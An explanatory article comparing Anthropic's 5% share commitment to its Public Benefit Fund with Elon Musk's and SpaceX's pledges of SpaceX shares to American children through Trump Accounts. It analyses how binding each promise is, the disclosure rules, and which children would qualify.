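# Musk's SpaceX share pledge and Anthropic's public benefit fund compared

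## The two announcements and their setting

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new entity, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (the Fund). Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, replied that the shares should go directly to the public. By the next morning he had promised one SpaceX share for every child in America.

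Both promises are of stock, not cash. A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a company has a billion shares, the holder of one owns a billionth of it, and the value of that share rises and falls with the company's. A company can issue some shares that carry votes and some that don't, and it can even issue shares that carry votes but no claim on its profits.

### The two companies

Anthropic has its offices in San Francisco and has seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial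 interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its charter's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status alone does not make Anthropic a charity or oblige it to give shares away, and the company can earn profits and pay them out to its owners like any other company.

The same filing describes an unusual set of share classes, which bear on the Fund because Anthropic made its commitment subject to stockholder approval. Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mostly by strategic business partners, have the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. A single Class F share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Anthropic planned to issue it, just before the listing was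 complete, to a company whose only initial members are the seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a further class that lets it choose a majority of the board.

SpaceX builds rockets and operates satellites. Since February 2026 it has also owned xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, so it competes directly with Anthropic. SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market in June 2026 through an initial public offering (IPO) that raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire. By mid-October the stock had fallen 35.3% from the peak it reached a few days after the listing, and his fortune was back below $1 trillion, according to ABC News' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026).

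In September, Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all said that AI development needed to slow down, and ABC News set the October announcements against growing public unease about the technology. SpaceX was due to report its quarterly earnings on Tuesday 20 October, and Anthropic was preparing a very large stock market listing that observers expected as soon as November. Each promise therefore reached current or future shareholders as well as the general public, though the timing is not evidence of anyone's motives.

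### The exchange of 18 and 19 October

Anthropic published its announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), on its website at 12:49 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 18 October. It also posted the news on social media that day. According to ABC News, Musk replied to the post, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public."

Nitzberg (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Elon Musk pledges to give every child in America a SpaceX share*, that the pledge followed the recommendation. Musk wrote that he would give one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" the following year, and added, "This will be the first of many." He did not explain what the "many" would be, which could mean more shares for the same children or other gifts to other people. He also gave no details of how the children would receive the shares. ABC News valued the pledge at about $10.66 billion, based on SpaceX's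 closing price the previous Friday.

Reports date the pledge to either Sunday or Monday. ABC News dated it to Monday 19 October. Nitzberg's story has a creation time of 5:06 a.m. Eastern that day, so Musk must have made the pledge within about sixteen hours of Anthropic's announcement. Time zones can explain the different dates, because 1 a.m. on Monday in New York is 10 p.m. on Sunday in California.

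Anthropic did not take up Musk's recommendation that day. On Monday afternoon, Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026), in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, reported that the company had not said whether the Fund's shares would go directly to Americans. Anthropic's announcement had already listed "direct distributions to specific populations" among the things the Fund might explore, alongside large donations to traditional nonprofits. Musk's recommendation was broader because it covered all of the shares and the whole public, while Anthropic had raised direct distribution as a possibility for only some of the shares.

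### What each side promised

Subject to stockholder approval, Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to the Fund, an Anthropic-owned company that will pursue public purposes Anthropic chooses. The board may then add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline (the additional 2% rule).

Musk promised on 19 October to give one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America (the October pledge). He said he would give the shares in 2027 and named no conditions.

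On 25 November, SpaceX said it would give one newly issued share for each active Trump Account, and Musk said he would match it, bringing the gift to two shares per child (the November expansion).

Congress created Trump Accounts in the 2025 tax law as tax-advantaged investment accounts for American children. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that one or possibly more of Anthropic's co-founders would give to the accounts within weeks, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (22 November 2026). Such a gift would come from the founders' own wealth, not from the Fund.

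The Fund is a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners are not personally liable for its debts, and is wholly owned by Anthropic. It is not a charity and has no legal duty to give money away. Anthropic said it chose this form over a 501(c)(3), the category for charities in the US tax code, so that it could adjust between different forms of giving. It gave job instability caused by AI as an example of a problem the Fund might address, and had already committed $200 million to that subject. It also said that none of the Anthropic shares in the LLC would go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad.

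News stories often mention the Fund together with two other Anthropic promises that are easily confused with it. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, listed all three for Fortune on 23 November. The other two are a pledge by the seven co-founders to give away 80% of their own equity and a scheme in which the company matches its employees' donations of shares. Inquisitr reported that the company gives up to three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for one for newer staff. The co-founders' pledge is the closest in kind to Musk's October pledge, since in both cases rich individuals promise to part with their own stock. But Musk was responding to the Fund, which is a commitment by a company.

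### Anthropic's listing since October

When the exchange took place, SpaceX had a public share price and Anthropic did not, but Anthropic gained one within five weeks. Anthropic (2026) filed publicly for a listing on 26 October, after a confidential filing earlier in the year. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began the next day on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed.

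The press has reported the amount raised as both $81 billion and $93.5 billion. The smaller figure covers the 980 million shares in the basic offering. The larger one adds 147 million shares that the underwriters, the banks running the sale, bought at the same price by using their option in full. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold about 313 million Class N shares for $26 billion to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

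A company's valuation is the price investors put on the whole of it. For a private company it comes from the latest funding round, and for a listed one from the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, and six months later its offer price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported. The shares reached $114.99 during the first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News, and closed at $97.17. The business cannot have changed that much in a few hours, so any dollar figure for either promise depends heavily on the date of the share price used.

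When a company issues new shares, each existing holder's percentage of the company falls, which is called dilution. The Fund holds about 847 million Class N shares, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. If that was exactly 5% of the company before the listing, Anthropic then had about 16.9 billion shares. The public offering and the private sale added some 1.4 billion more, so the Fund's stake would now be about 4.6%. The November expansion will also dilute SpaceX's shareholders, because one of the two shares for each child will be new.

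The last of the terms is the lock-up, a period after a stock market listing in which insiders such as founders and employees may not sell or transfer their shares. Dina (2026) reported for The Next Web, in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, that Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Many of them can neither sell nor give away the bulk of the rest until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The limit on giving matters here as much as the limit on selling, since a donor may have to wait for the same date as a seller.

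The listing gave the Fund's stake a market price but did not move any of it to a beneficiary. On 21 November Faisal wrote that none of the potential money from Anthropic's Fund, staff pledges and matches had yet gone out, and a day later Pollard still described the 5% as something the company planned to dedicate. Musk had set the October pledge for 2027, so that gift was not yet due.

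## How firmly each promise binds the one who made it

Neither gift had reached anyone by late November 2026, so for now the two promises differ mainly in how easily the people who made them could back out. A gift of shares can pass through four stages. It is a stated intention when the giver announces a plan, and an approved decision once everyone whose consent the giver needs has agreed. It becomes an enforceable duty if someone outside the giver's control could sue to make the giver carry it out, and a completed transfer when the shares belong to someone else. Many gifts skip the third stage because the giver just hands them over.

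By late November the promises stood as follows.

| Promise | Stage reached | What would move it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 5% for the Fund | A company decision that still needed stockholder approval on 26 October; one press report of 21 November has the Fund already holding the shares | A record of the vote, then a gift to someone outside Anthropic |
| The additional 2% rule | A stated intention, which the board may or may not act on | A rise in Anthropic's value and a board decision |
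| SpaceX's new share for each active Trump Account | A company commitment of 25 November that depends on outside approvals | The approvals, then delivery, which Musk expects in December |
| Musk's own share | A stated intention, which he repeated in late November | Delivery after his lock-up ends in June 2027 |
| The Anthropic co-founders' 80% | A stated intention | Gifts by each founder |

### The stockholder vote at Anthropic

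In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that 5% of its shares "will be committed today", subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's leadership had made the decision, but stockholders could still refuse it, so the commitment was not final on 18 October. It still needed their approval on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

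The evidence after that date is indirect. Faisal reported on 21 November that the Fund holds about 847 million Class N shares, which implies that Anthropic had issued them by then, presumably with its stockholders' approval. A day later, Pollard still described the 5% as something the company planned to dedicate. Both accounts can be right if the Fund already holds the shares but their use is only planned. It seems more likely than not that stockholders approved the Fund before the listing, but a company filing that records the vote would be much better evidence than an inference from two news stories.

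How much the vote could restrain anyone depends on whether it came before or after the listing, when the founders' company was to receive the Class F share and its 50.1% of the general vote. The Class A shares, including those the public bought, divide the remaining 49.9% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. In a simple majority vote after the listing, the seven co-founders could have approved the Fund without any other stockholder. Before the listing there was no Class F share, so other holders' votes would have counted for more.

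In either case, approval only allows the company to put shares into the Fund. It gives nobody outside the company a right to receive them.

### What the board may do later

The additional 2% rule is looser still, because any addition is at the board's discretion. If Anthropic's value rose by half, the board could add nothing without breaking any promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that, as of 21 October, Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline from which it would measure the rise. Without that number, outsiders can't tell when an addition would fall due. The company said it would publish more about the milestones in the coming months.

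This board may be more willing than most. According to Zinner, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors, and stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. The trustees choose their own successors, so a majority of the board is elected by people who gain nothing if the shares stay with investors.

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue if the directors ignore the company's public purpose. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law gives no such right to the people the purpose is meant to help, so a displaced worker who hoped for money from the Fund could not sue the directors for failing to provide it.

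Public benefit status does give directors legal room to be generous. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, explained this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider such worries. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors could defend a large gift against investors who wanted the money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit becomes costly. Other experts in the story said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

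### The choice of an LLC over a charity

If Anthropic had set up the Fund as a 501(c)(3) charity, it could never have taken the shares back. Such a charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, and if it closes, whatever is left must go to another charitable or public use. State attorneys general can sue if its managers misuse the money. An LLC with a single owner has none of these restrictions unless the owner writes them in. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the Fund as "a new entity within the company", which is a fair description because shares put into the Fund move from one part of Anthropic to another.

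Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, objected in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the LLC would not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back if it chose. He is right under the ordinary rules for LLCs, which let a sole owner rewrite the company's governing agreement, replace its managers, or close it and keep what it holds.

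Dean compared the Fund with a private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. US tax law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, and it heavily taxes any shortfall the foundation doesn't make up in time. Dean's point was that even this modest minimum would not apply to the Fund. At the $83 offer price that Anthropic (2026) announced, 847 million shares are worth about $70 billion. The Fund has no required annual payout, whereas a private foundation of that size would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year.

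Anthropic says it wants to be able to switch between forms of giving, which is an advantage for some of the uses it has in mind. A charity can give money to individuals, but it has to choose them on charitable grounds such as poverty or distress. An LLC could pay everyone in an occupation that AI had disrupted, without checking whether each person was in need. Tax law also limits how much of one business a private foundation and its insiders may together own, which makes a foundation awkward for holding a large block of a single company's stock.

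Flexibility explains why Anthropic would want an LLC, but it doesn't resolve the worry that the company could take the shares back. Anthropic could keep every form of giving open and still give up that power. The LLC's agreement could bar any share from returning to the company and require an outside body, perhaps the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to approve any change to that rule. Dean's objection describes what an LLC permits by default, and such an agreement could permit much less. Anthropic had not published the governance terms as of 21 October, so whether it has set such limits is unclear.

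Anthropic has voluntarily accepted one restriction, which bars the use of the LLC's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. The law would have imposed most of this on a private foundation, which may not support candidates and faces heavy taxes if it lobbies, but the Fund's restriction depends on Anthropic keeping its word. It covers only the equity the LLC holds, so it doesn't restrict Anthropic's lobbying from its ordinary revenue.

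According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had not said by 21 October who would oversee the Fund, and had named no recipients or payment schedule. On 26 October the paper still described the governance and beneficiaries as undecided. Some of this is normal for a week-old fund, but a promise without recipients, amounts or dates is very hard to break, because at no point could anyone say that Anthropic had failed to keep it.

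### Musk's post and the law of contract

Musk was more specific in October, when he gave an amount, a year and a source for the shares. Even so, it is very unlikely that anyone could enforce his pledge.

American courts enforce bargains but generally not promises to make a gift. For a promise to become a contract, the other side has to give something in exchange, such as money, work or a promise of its own. Lawyers call this consideration. Musk asked for and received nothing from the children, so his post created no contract.

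The main exception is reliance. Courts can enforce a promise that nobody bargained for if someone reasonably acted on it and breaking it would cause a serious injustice, as when an employee retires because her employer has promised her a pension. They may award less than the full amount. This exception seems unlikely to help a child waiting for a SpaceX share, which Marketplace priced at about $150 on 20 October. A family that opened an account in the hope of receiving one would have lost a little time, and a court could limit any award to that loss.

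Some states are more willing to enforce promises to charities because charities plan around their donors' pledges, but Musk named no charity. He also left open some terms that a court would want to know. *One SpaceX share for every kid* (2026), a page on Inside the Suits, a website that checks executives' public statements against their filings, notes that "every kid in America" doesn't settle how to count a child or where the shares would go.

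Anthropic's post also promised a gift in exchange for nothing, and it named nobody who could claim to have relied on it. Under these rules, neither promise is an enforceable duty to the public. The practical difference is that people will be able to check Musk's promise at the end of 2027, while Anthropic's has no such date. This matters because the main pressure on both is public embarrassment, which works better when people can check the promise.

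A signed contract would bind Musk more firmly than a pledge. In 2022 he agreed in writing to buy Twitter for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw. Twitter sued him in Delaware, and he completed the purchase at the agreed price. Musk has also signed a contract with the underwriters about the SpaceX shares he now promises to give away, but it delays the gift by barring him from transferring them until June 2027, with limited exceptions.

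### What SpaceX's release adds

The November expansion added SpaceX as a second giver. In a release to investors, SpaceX (2026) called its half of the gift "a commitment". This is firmer than a social media post because the company itself made the commitment and specified the class of share (Class A) and which accounts would receive one (those "currently active"). A listed company also must not knowingly mislead investors about its plans. But that rule protects people who trade the stock, so a child who received nothing could not use it to claim a share.

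The release also gives SpaceX some ways out. Inside the Suits reports that SpaceX made the gifts dependent on "third-party and government approvals". The company also included the standard notice about forward-looking statements, which cites the federal laws that can protect a company from investors' lawsuits if a plan it described with proper warnings falls through. The release gives no date, but Musk posted that the company's share would arrive in December and his own when his lock-up expires in June.

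The release also changed the terms of Musk's own gift. In October he promised a share to every child, without conditions. In the release, SpaceX said he would "personally match the number of shares donated by SpaceX". Read literally, this more formal version commits him to less, because he would have nothing to match if the approvals never came and SpaceX gave no shares. Musk's own posts contain no such condition. Within hours of the release, he wrote that every child in America would receive two shares, one from the company and one from him.

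Musk has meanwhile made the promise larger. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, reported on 28 November that he had vowed to give a share every year. For the years after 2027, this is only a stated intention, like his October remark that the gift would be "the first of many".

### How a completed gift would show up

If Musk keeps his pledge, a public filing should record it. Directors, senior executives and other insiders of a listed US company report changes in their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 4. The form gives the number of shares, a code for the type of transaction, including a specific code for gifts, and the number of shares the insider still owns. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, so he would have to report a gift within two business days.

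Musk's previous report, filed on 17 June 2026, lists about 842 million Class A shares and 3.8 billion Class B shares in his revocable trust. Inside the Suits puts his total at about 4.8 billion, including smaller holdings in other trusts. The United States has about 72 million people under 18, so giving each of them one share would take about 1.5% of what he held. A gift limited to active Trump Accounts would be smaller, though nobody had published the number of active accounts by 26 November.

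A Form 4 would prove that Musk had transferred the shares, but not necessarily that children had received them. If he gave the shares to a charity or some other intermediary first, the form could record a gift well before any child owned a share. The Treasury reports on what goes into the accounts, so its figures could show whether the shares had reached them.

The SpaceX half of the gift won't appear on a Form 4, because the company is creating new shares and no insider is giving any up. The new shares would instead show up in SpaceX's share count, which was 13,581,063,709 on 15 October. On 26 November, Inside the Suits had found nothing about the gifts in the company's SEC filings, but that was only a day after the announcement, too early to tell much about whether the shares will arrive.

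Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on Anthropic's board, so the same form would record gifts of their personal stock, but not gifts by the Fund. Unlike a private foundation, an LLC doesn't have to publish a yearly tax return listing its assets and grants, and EconoTimes cites the Associated Press on LLCs' lighter disclosure requirements. Brian Mittendorf, chair of Ohio State University's accounting department, warned that it may be harder to judge how much good the Fund does if its money bypasses ordinary charities. Outsiders will have to rely largely on Anthropic's company reports and the public benefit report it has promised.

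Outsiders might still be able to tell if the Fund gives shares to an independent nonprofit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when their holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. If the Fund holds Class N shares, as Faisal reported, the donated shares would generally become voting stock, while those kept in the Fund would remain Class N.

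### Earlier pledges

Musk has made a conditional offer on social media before. In October 2021 David Beasley, who then led the UN World Food Programme, said that $6 billion from the very rich could help 42 million people at risk of starvation. Musk replied that he would sell Tesla stock "right now" and pay if the agency could describe exactly how $6 billion would solve world hunger. About two weeks later the agency published a $6.6 billion plan to feed those 42 million people for a year. Musk gave away Tesla shares worth about $5.7 billion that November, but to his own foundation.

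Whether Musk broke a promise is debatable. Beasley had never said that the money would end world hunger, and the plan didn't claim it would, so Musk could fairly say that the agency had not met his condition. The episode still matters for the October pledge because it shows how much can depend on the wording of a post. The public also didn't learn of the Tesla gift until February 2022, from a securities filing. The SEC has since shortened the deadline for reporting gifts to two business days, so the public should learn of a gift of SpaceX shares much sooner.

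Musk's foundation has been slow to pass money on. The New York Times reported in 2024 that it had given away less than the 5% legal minimum for three years running, and that it fell short by $421 million in 2023. That was not in itself illegal, since a foundation has until the end of the following year to make up a shortfall. But the slow giving suggests that Dean's comparison makes foundations look slightly better than they are. A donor can complete a gift to a foundation and take the tax deduction long before anyone in need sees the money, and the law requires the foundation to pay it out only gradually.

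The co-founders of Anthropic have a much shorter record. Fortune (2026) reported in June that all seven had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, while EconoTimes describes the pledge as covering 80% of their equity in the company. The two amounts would be nearly equal for a founder who owns little besides Anthropic stock. The stock has traded publicly only since 19 November, so it is too early to judge whether the founders are keeping the pledge. Anthropic itself has made some smaller promises that are easier to check. In June it said that at least 400 organizations hosting members of its Claude Corps program would each receive a $10,000 grant.

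Neither the founders' pledge nor Musk's post is legally binding by itself, because each is a promise to give in exchange for nothing. The headline of Canelakes' Fortune story about Anthropic's three promises included the words "voluntary, revocable". In 2012 Musk also signed the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away most of their wealth. Its organizers describe it as a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

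Any of these donors could bind themselves by signing an agreement with a particular charity, which courts are more willing to enforce when the charity has made plans around the money. As far as their lock-ups allow, they could also move shares now into an irrevocable trust or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. They would still have a say in where the money went but could not take the shares back.

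## How SpaceX shares would reach children

When Musk made the October pledge, he didn't say how each child would get a share. Almazora (2026), in *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test*, found one hint in Musk's thanks to Brad Gerstner, an investor who helped design Trump Accounts, for "helping enable this". On 19 October, President Trump wrote that the shares would come through Trump Accounts. A day later, nobody had announced detailed eligibility rules or a transfer schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026). SpaceX confirmed the use of Trump Accounts on 25 November, when it announced the November expansion.

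### What is due, and when

Only the company's share is new among the two in the November expansion. In its release, SpaceX described Musk's matching share as "part of his pledge" to give every child a share, so it is the share he had already promised in October.

The company's contribution is due in December 2026 and Musk's in June 2027, when his lock-up ends. Inside the Suits traced the June date to SpaceX's prospectus, which locks up all of his shares for 366 days, until 12 June 2027, and rules out early release. He could give any away sooner only with Goldman Sachs's written consent or under one of the prospectus's exceptions.

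On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, Musk promised to give a further share every year. He did not say which year the gifts would start, and two days later neither he nor SpaceX had explained how they would work, according to Lin.

The December transfer had not begun by Sunday 6 December, when Musk wrote that he hoped to distribute "the first SpaceX shares within a week or so", according to The News International's *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts* (2026). A 180-day lock-up on SpaceX stock was due to end on 8 December. Such lock-ups usually apply to a company's executives and often stop the company itself from issuing shares, so the end of this one could allow the gift to go ahead.

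Musk didn't say whose shares would go out first. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and her husband Robert have promised more than 2 million children a share each from their own holdings, also through Trump Accounts in December. Any SpaceX shares that appear in children's accounts this month could be the Shotwells' rather than the company's.

### How the accounts work

A Trump Account is a type of traditional individual retirement account (IRA), the standard American account for private retirement saving, adapted for children. A financial firm acts as trustee and holds the assets for the child, and a parent or guardian manages the account. To be eligible, a child must have a Social Security number and be under 18 at the end of the year in which the account is opened, but does not have to be a citizen.

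The IRS's proposed regulations, *Trump Accounts* (2026), normally bar withdrawals until the "growth period" ends on 31 December of the year the child turns 17. After that, the account mostly follows ordinary IRA rules. The owner pays income tax on most withdrawals and usually an extra 10% on those made before age 59½, with exceptions for costs such as college and a first home.

Families, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year. An IRS notice on the accounts exempts some contributions from that limit, including "qualified general contributions", which under the 2025 law are gifts from governments or charities to a whole class of children. SpaceX's release doesn't specify which category its shares would fall into. The two shares together were worth about $255 at the 25 November price, so few families would be affected even if the shares counted toward the limit. The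 category matters more to donors, because a company or person would have to give through a charity to use the exemption.

The federal government also puts $1,000 into the account of each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028 if a parent asks for it. According to the IRS, the parent does this by checking a box on Form 4547, the form for opening an account.

### Automatic enrolment and claiming

Contributions began on 4 July 2026, and at first a child had an account only if a parent had signed up. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Big Beautiful Success Story* (2026), published on 10 August, put enrolment at seven million children. The Treasury then decided to create accounts without waiting for parents, and on 1 October it began opening up to 60 million accounts, as CBS News' *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids* (2026) describes.

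The White House counted almost 70 million Trump Accounts as of 7 October, more than 60 million of them opened automatically. About 72 million people in the country are under 18, so nearly every child who could have an account now has one. Cohn (2026), in *Treasury offers auto enrollment for Trump Accounts*, described automatic enrollment as a pathway for philanthropic gifts to reach millions of children. Without it, a donor could have reached every child only if every parent had filled in a form.

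A parent still has to claim an automatic account before managing it. This takes three steps:

1. Open the Trump Accounts app or website.
2. Verify their own identity.
3. Verify their relationship to the child.

Parents must still act to get the $1,000 and any employer contributions, according to Almazora's *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (2026). A newborn's account can therefore be empty.

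Parents claimed fewer than 1% of the automatic accounts in the first week, or under 600,000, according to Tiarsmith (2026) in *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*. They claimed nearly a million over the Thanksgiving weekend, according to The News International, citing CNBC. The main reason for the jump was probably SpaceX's gift, which the company had announced the evening before the holiday.

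### The rules for donated stock

During the growth period, the money in a Trump Account may go only into low-cost index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies. The Treasury's first approved list had five funds, from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. In temporary regulations that took effect on 30 September, the Treasury and the IRS also allowed the accounts to receive gifts of publicly traded stock, although a share in one company would seem to break the index-fund rule. They argued that donated stock is different because nobody uses the account's money to buy it.

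According to Almazora, a family can't refuse the stock and generally can't sell it until five years have passed or the growth period ends, whichever comes first. If the SpaceX share arrives in December 2026, a child born in 2020 has to keep it until December 2031, while one born in 2011 can sell at the end of 2028. The child born in 2020 could swap the share for an index fund in 2031 but would normally have to leave the money in the account until 2038.

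The exceptions are narrow. A family may sell early after certain corporate transactions or if an exchange delists the stock, but not because the company's finances are getting worse. If someone sells too early, the trustee must buy back the same number and class of shares. The exception for corporate transactions could become relevant to SpaceX, because Musk said in October that SpaceX and Tesla, his electric car company, had formed committees to explore a merger, though they had agreed no terms and might never do so.

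The Treasury says the holding period is meant to attract donors, who hope families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". Jane Ditelberg, chief tax strategist at the wealth manager Northern Trust, gave another reason, which is that donors don't want a wave of selling to push down the price. This concern seems minor for SpaceX's own gift, because even 70 million shares would be less than 1% of the company's 8.25 billion Class A shares. They would, however, be a larger part of the shares that trade.

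Critics say families have too little control over the gift. Carolyn Schenck, a former national fraud counsel at the IRS, pointed out that a charity can normally refuse a gift or sell it, whereas here the donor sets the terms. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that families could choose neither the asset nor when to sell it. Both are right about the rules, but the family pays nothing for the share, so even if its price collapsed, the child would be no worse off than without the gift. The main risk is disappointment, especially for a child whose account would hold only SpaceX stock.

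The rules may also change, because they are temporary and the Treasury can revise them after public comment. Ditelberg also saw room for a legal challenge, because a court could treat a requirement to hold one company's stock as an investment decision, which the law restricts. Judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, since the Supreme Court ended that practice, known as Chevron deference, in 2024. State law generally lets people refuse a gift, and Ditelberg said it was unclear how the new rules fit with that right.

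### Which children "every child" would cover

Musk has promised shares to "every kid in America", while SpaceX has promised them to every "currently active" account. These promises differ for children who have no account, have one that nobody has claimed, or are about to become too old for one.

The most important case is an unclaimed account, and the published terms don't settle whether it qualifies. Almost 70 million children qualify if "active" means that the account exists, but the number could be much lower if it means that a parent has claimed it. By the White House's October count, parents had opened fewer than 10 million accounts themselves, and no total for claims since then has appeared. Lin reported on 28 November that SpaceX hadn't said whether unclaimed accounts would qualify.

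There is some evidence for each reading. Musk's repeated promise to every child fits the broader reading much better, as does the Treasury's decision to open accounts for children whose parents had done nothing. In his post of 6 December, Musk told parents to be sure to claim their child's account, which suggests that claiming matters. But this could just be practical advice, since a parent has to claim the account to see the share either way.

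The word "currently" is also a problem because, taken literally, it fixes the list on 25 November, the day of the release. If accounts also had to be claimed by then, parents who signed in over Thanksgiving were too late, and Musk's December reminder came after the deadline. SpaceX seems more likely to use a later date, but it has not named one.

**A child without a Social Security number** can't have a Trump Account, so under the terms that child can't receive the company's share. The rule excludes children who are in the country illegally and many who live there lawfully, such as the children of some temporary workers. Musk's own wording includes these children, since they are in America, but he would need another way to reach them, and he mentioned none in his November posts.

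A 17-year-old who turns 18 before June 2027 could sell their SpaceX share within weeks of getting it. Someone born in March 2009, for example, can have an account because they will still be under 18 at the end of 2026. If the account is active, they should get the share in December, and their growth period ends on 31 December. A younger sibling might have to wait five years to sell.

This teenager's account probably couldn't accept Musk's share. By June 2027 the account will be past its growth period, and ordinary IRA rules allow new contributions only in cash and only up to what the owner has earned. The exemption for gifts to a whole class of children covers only those who will still be under 18 at the end of the year of the gift. The same problem probably affects everyone born in 2009, roughly four million people, including those who will still be 17 in June. Musk could give them a share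 outside the accounts, or transfer it before the end of 2026 if he could get an exception to his lock-up. Otherwise they would receive one of the two shares he promised.

A baby born in 2027 will have no account when SpaceX transfers its shares in December 2026, so the baby won't receive the company's gift. Whether the baby gets a share from Musk depends on which of his commitments he follows. SpaceX said he would match the number of shares it donates, which won't include one for a child not yet born. In October, however, he promised to give every child a share in 2027, which would include a baby born by the day he makes the transfer. His yearly gift could cover the baby later. If the baby is a US citizen, a parent can request the federal $1,000 whatever Musk decides.

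### The Dell and Shotwell gifts

Two couples had promised large gifts through Trump Accounts before Musk did, and both defined their recipients more precisely.

| Donor | Gift to each child | Who qualifies | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and Susan Dell | $250 in cash | The first 25 million children aged 10 and under in ZIP codes with a median income below $150,000 | Announced December 2025 |
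| Gwynne and Robert Shotwell | One existing SpaceX share | Children aged 11 to 17 in ZIP codes with a median family income of $57,000 or less | Announced July 2026, due in December |
| SpaceX | One new SpaceX share | Every "currently active" Trump Account | Announced November 2026, due in December |
| Elon Musk | One existing SpaceX share | Every child, or as many as SpaceX gives to | Announced October 2026, due in June 2027 |

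The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) announced that Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Technologies, and his wife had committed $6.25 billion, or $250 for each of 25 million children. The gift is for children born too early to get the federal $1,000, and it has age and income limits, which the Senate Republican Leader (2026) later quoted from the White House. Because the Dells gave cash, the money goes into index funds and the holding period for donated stock doesn't apply.

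Inside the Suits says Trump Accounts have already received the Dells' gifts. By late November people and institutions had put more than $9 billion into the accounts, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent. The system can evidently deliver cash on a large scale, but this doesn't show it can deliver stock. On 21 October Almazora wrote that the shares from the Shotwells' pledge, the earlier of the two stock pledges, had not yet been distributed.

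The Shotwells made their pledge in July, almost three months before the Treasury opened the accounts to stock. Gwynne Shotwell's announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), promised shares to children aged 11 to 17 in areas "with lower average household incomes", with some extra emphasis on central Texas, where the couple live. Children in this age range are too old for the Dells' gift. The pledged shares are about a fifth of the Class A stock that Shotwell owns or has an option to buy, according to *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026).

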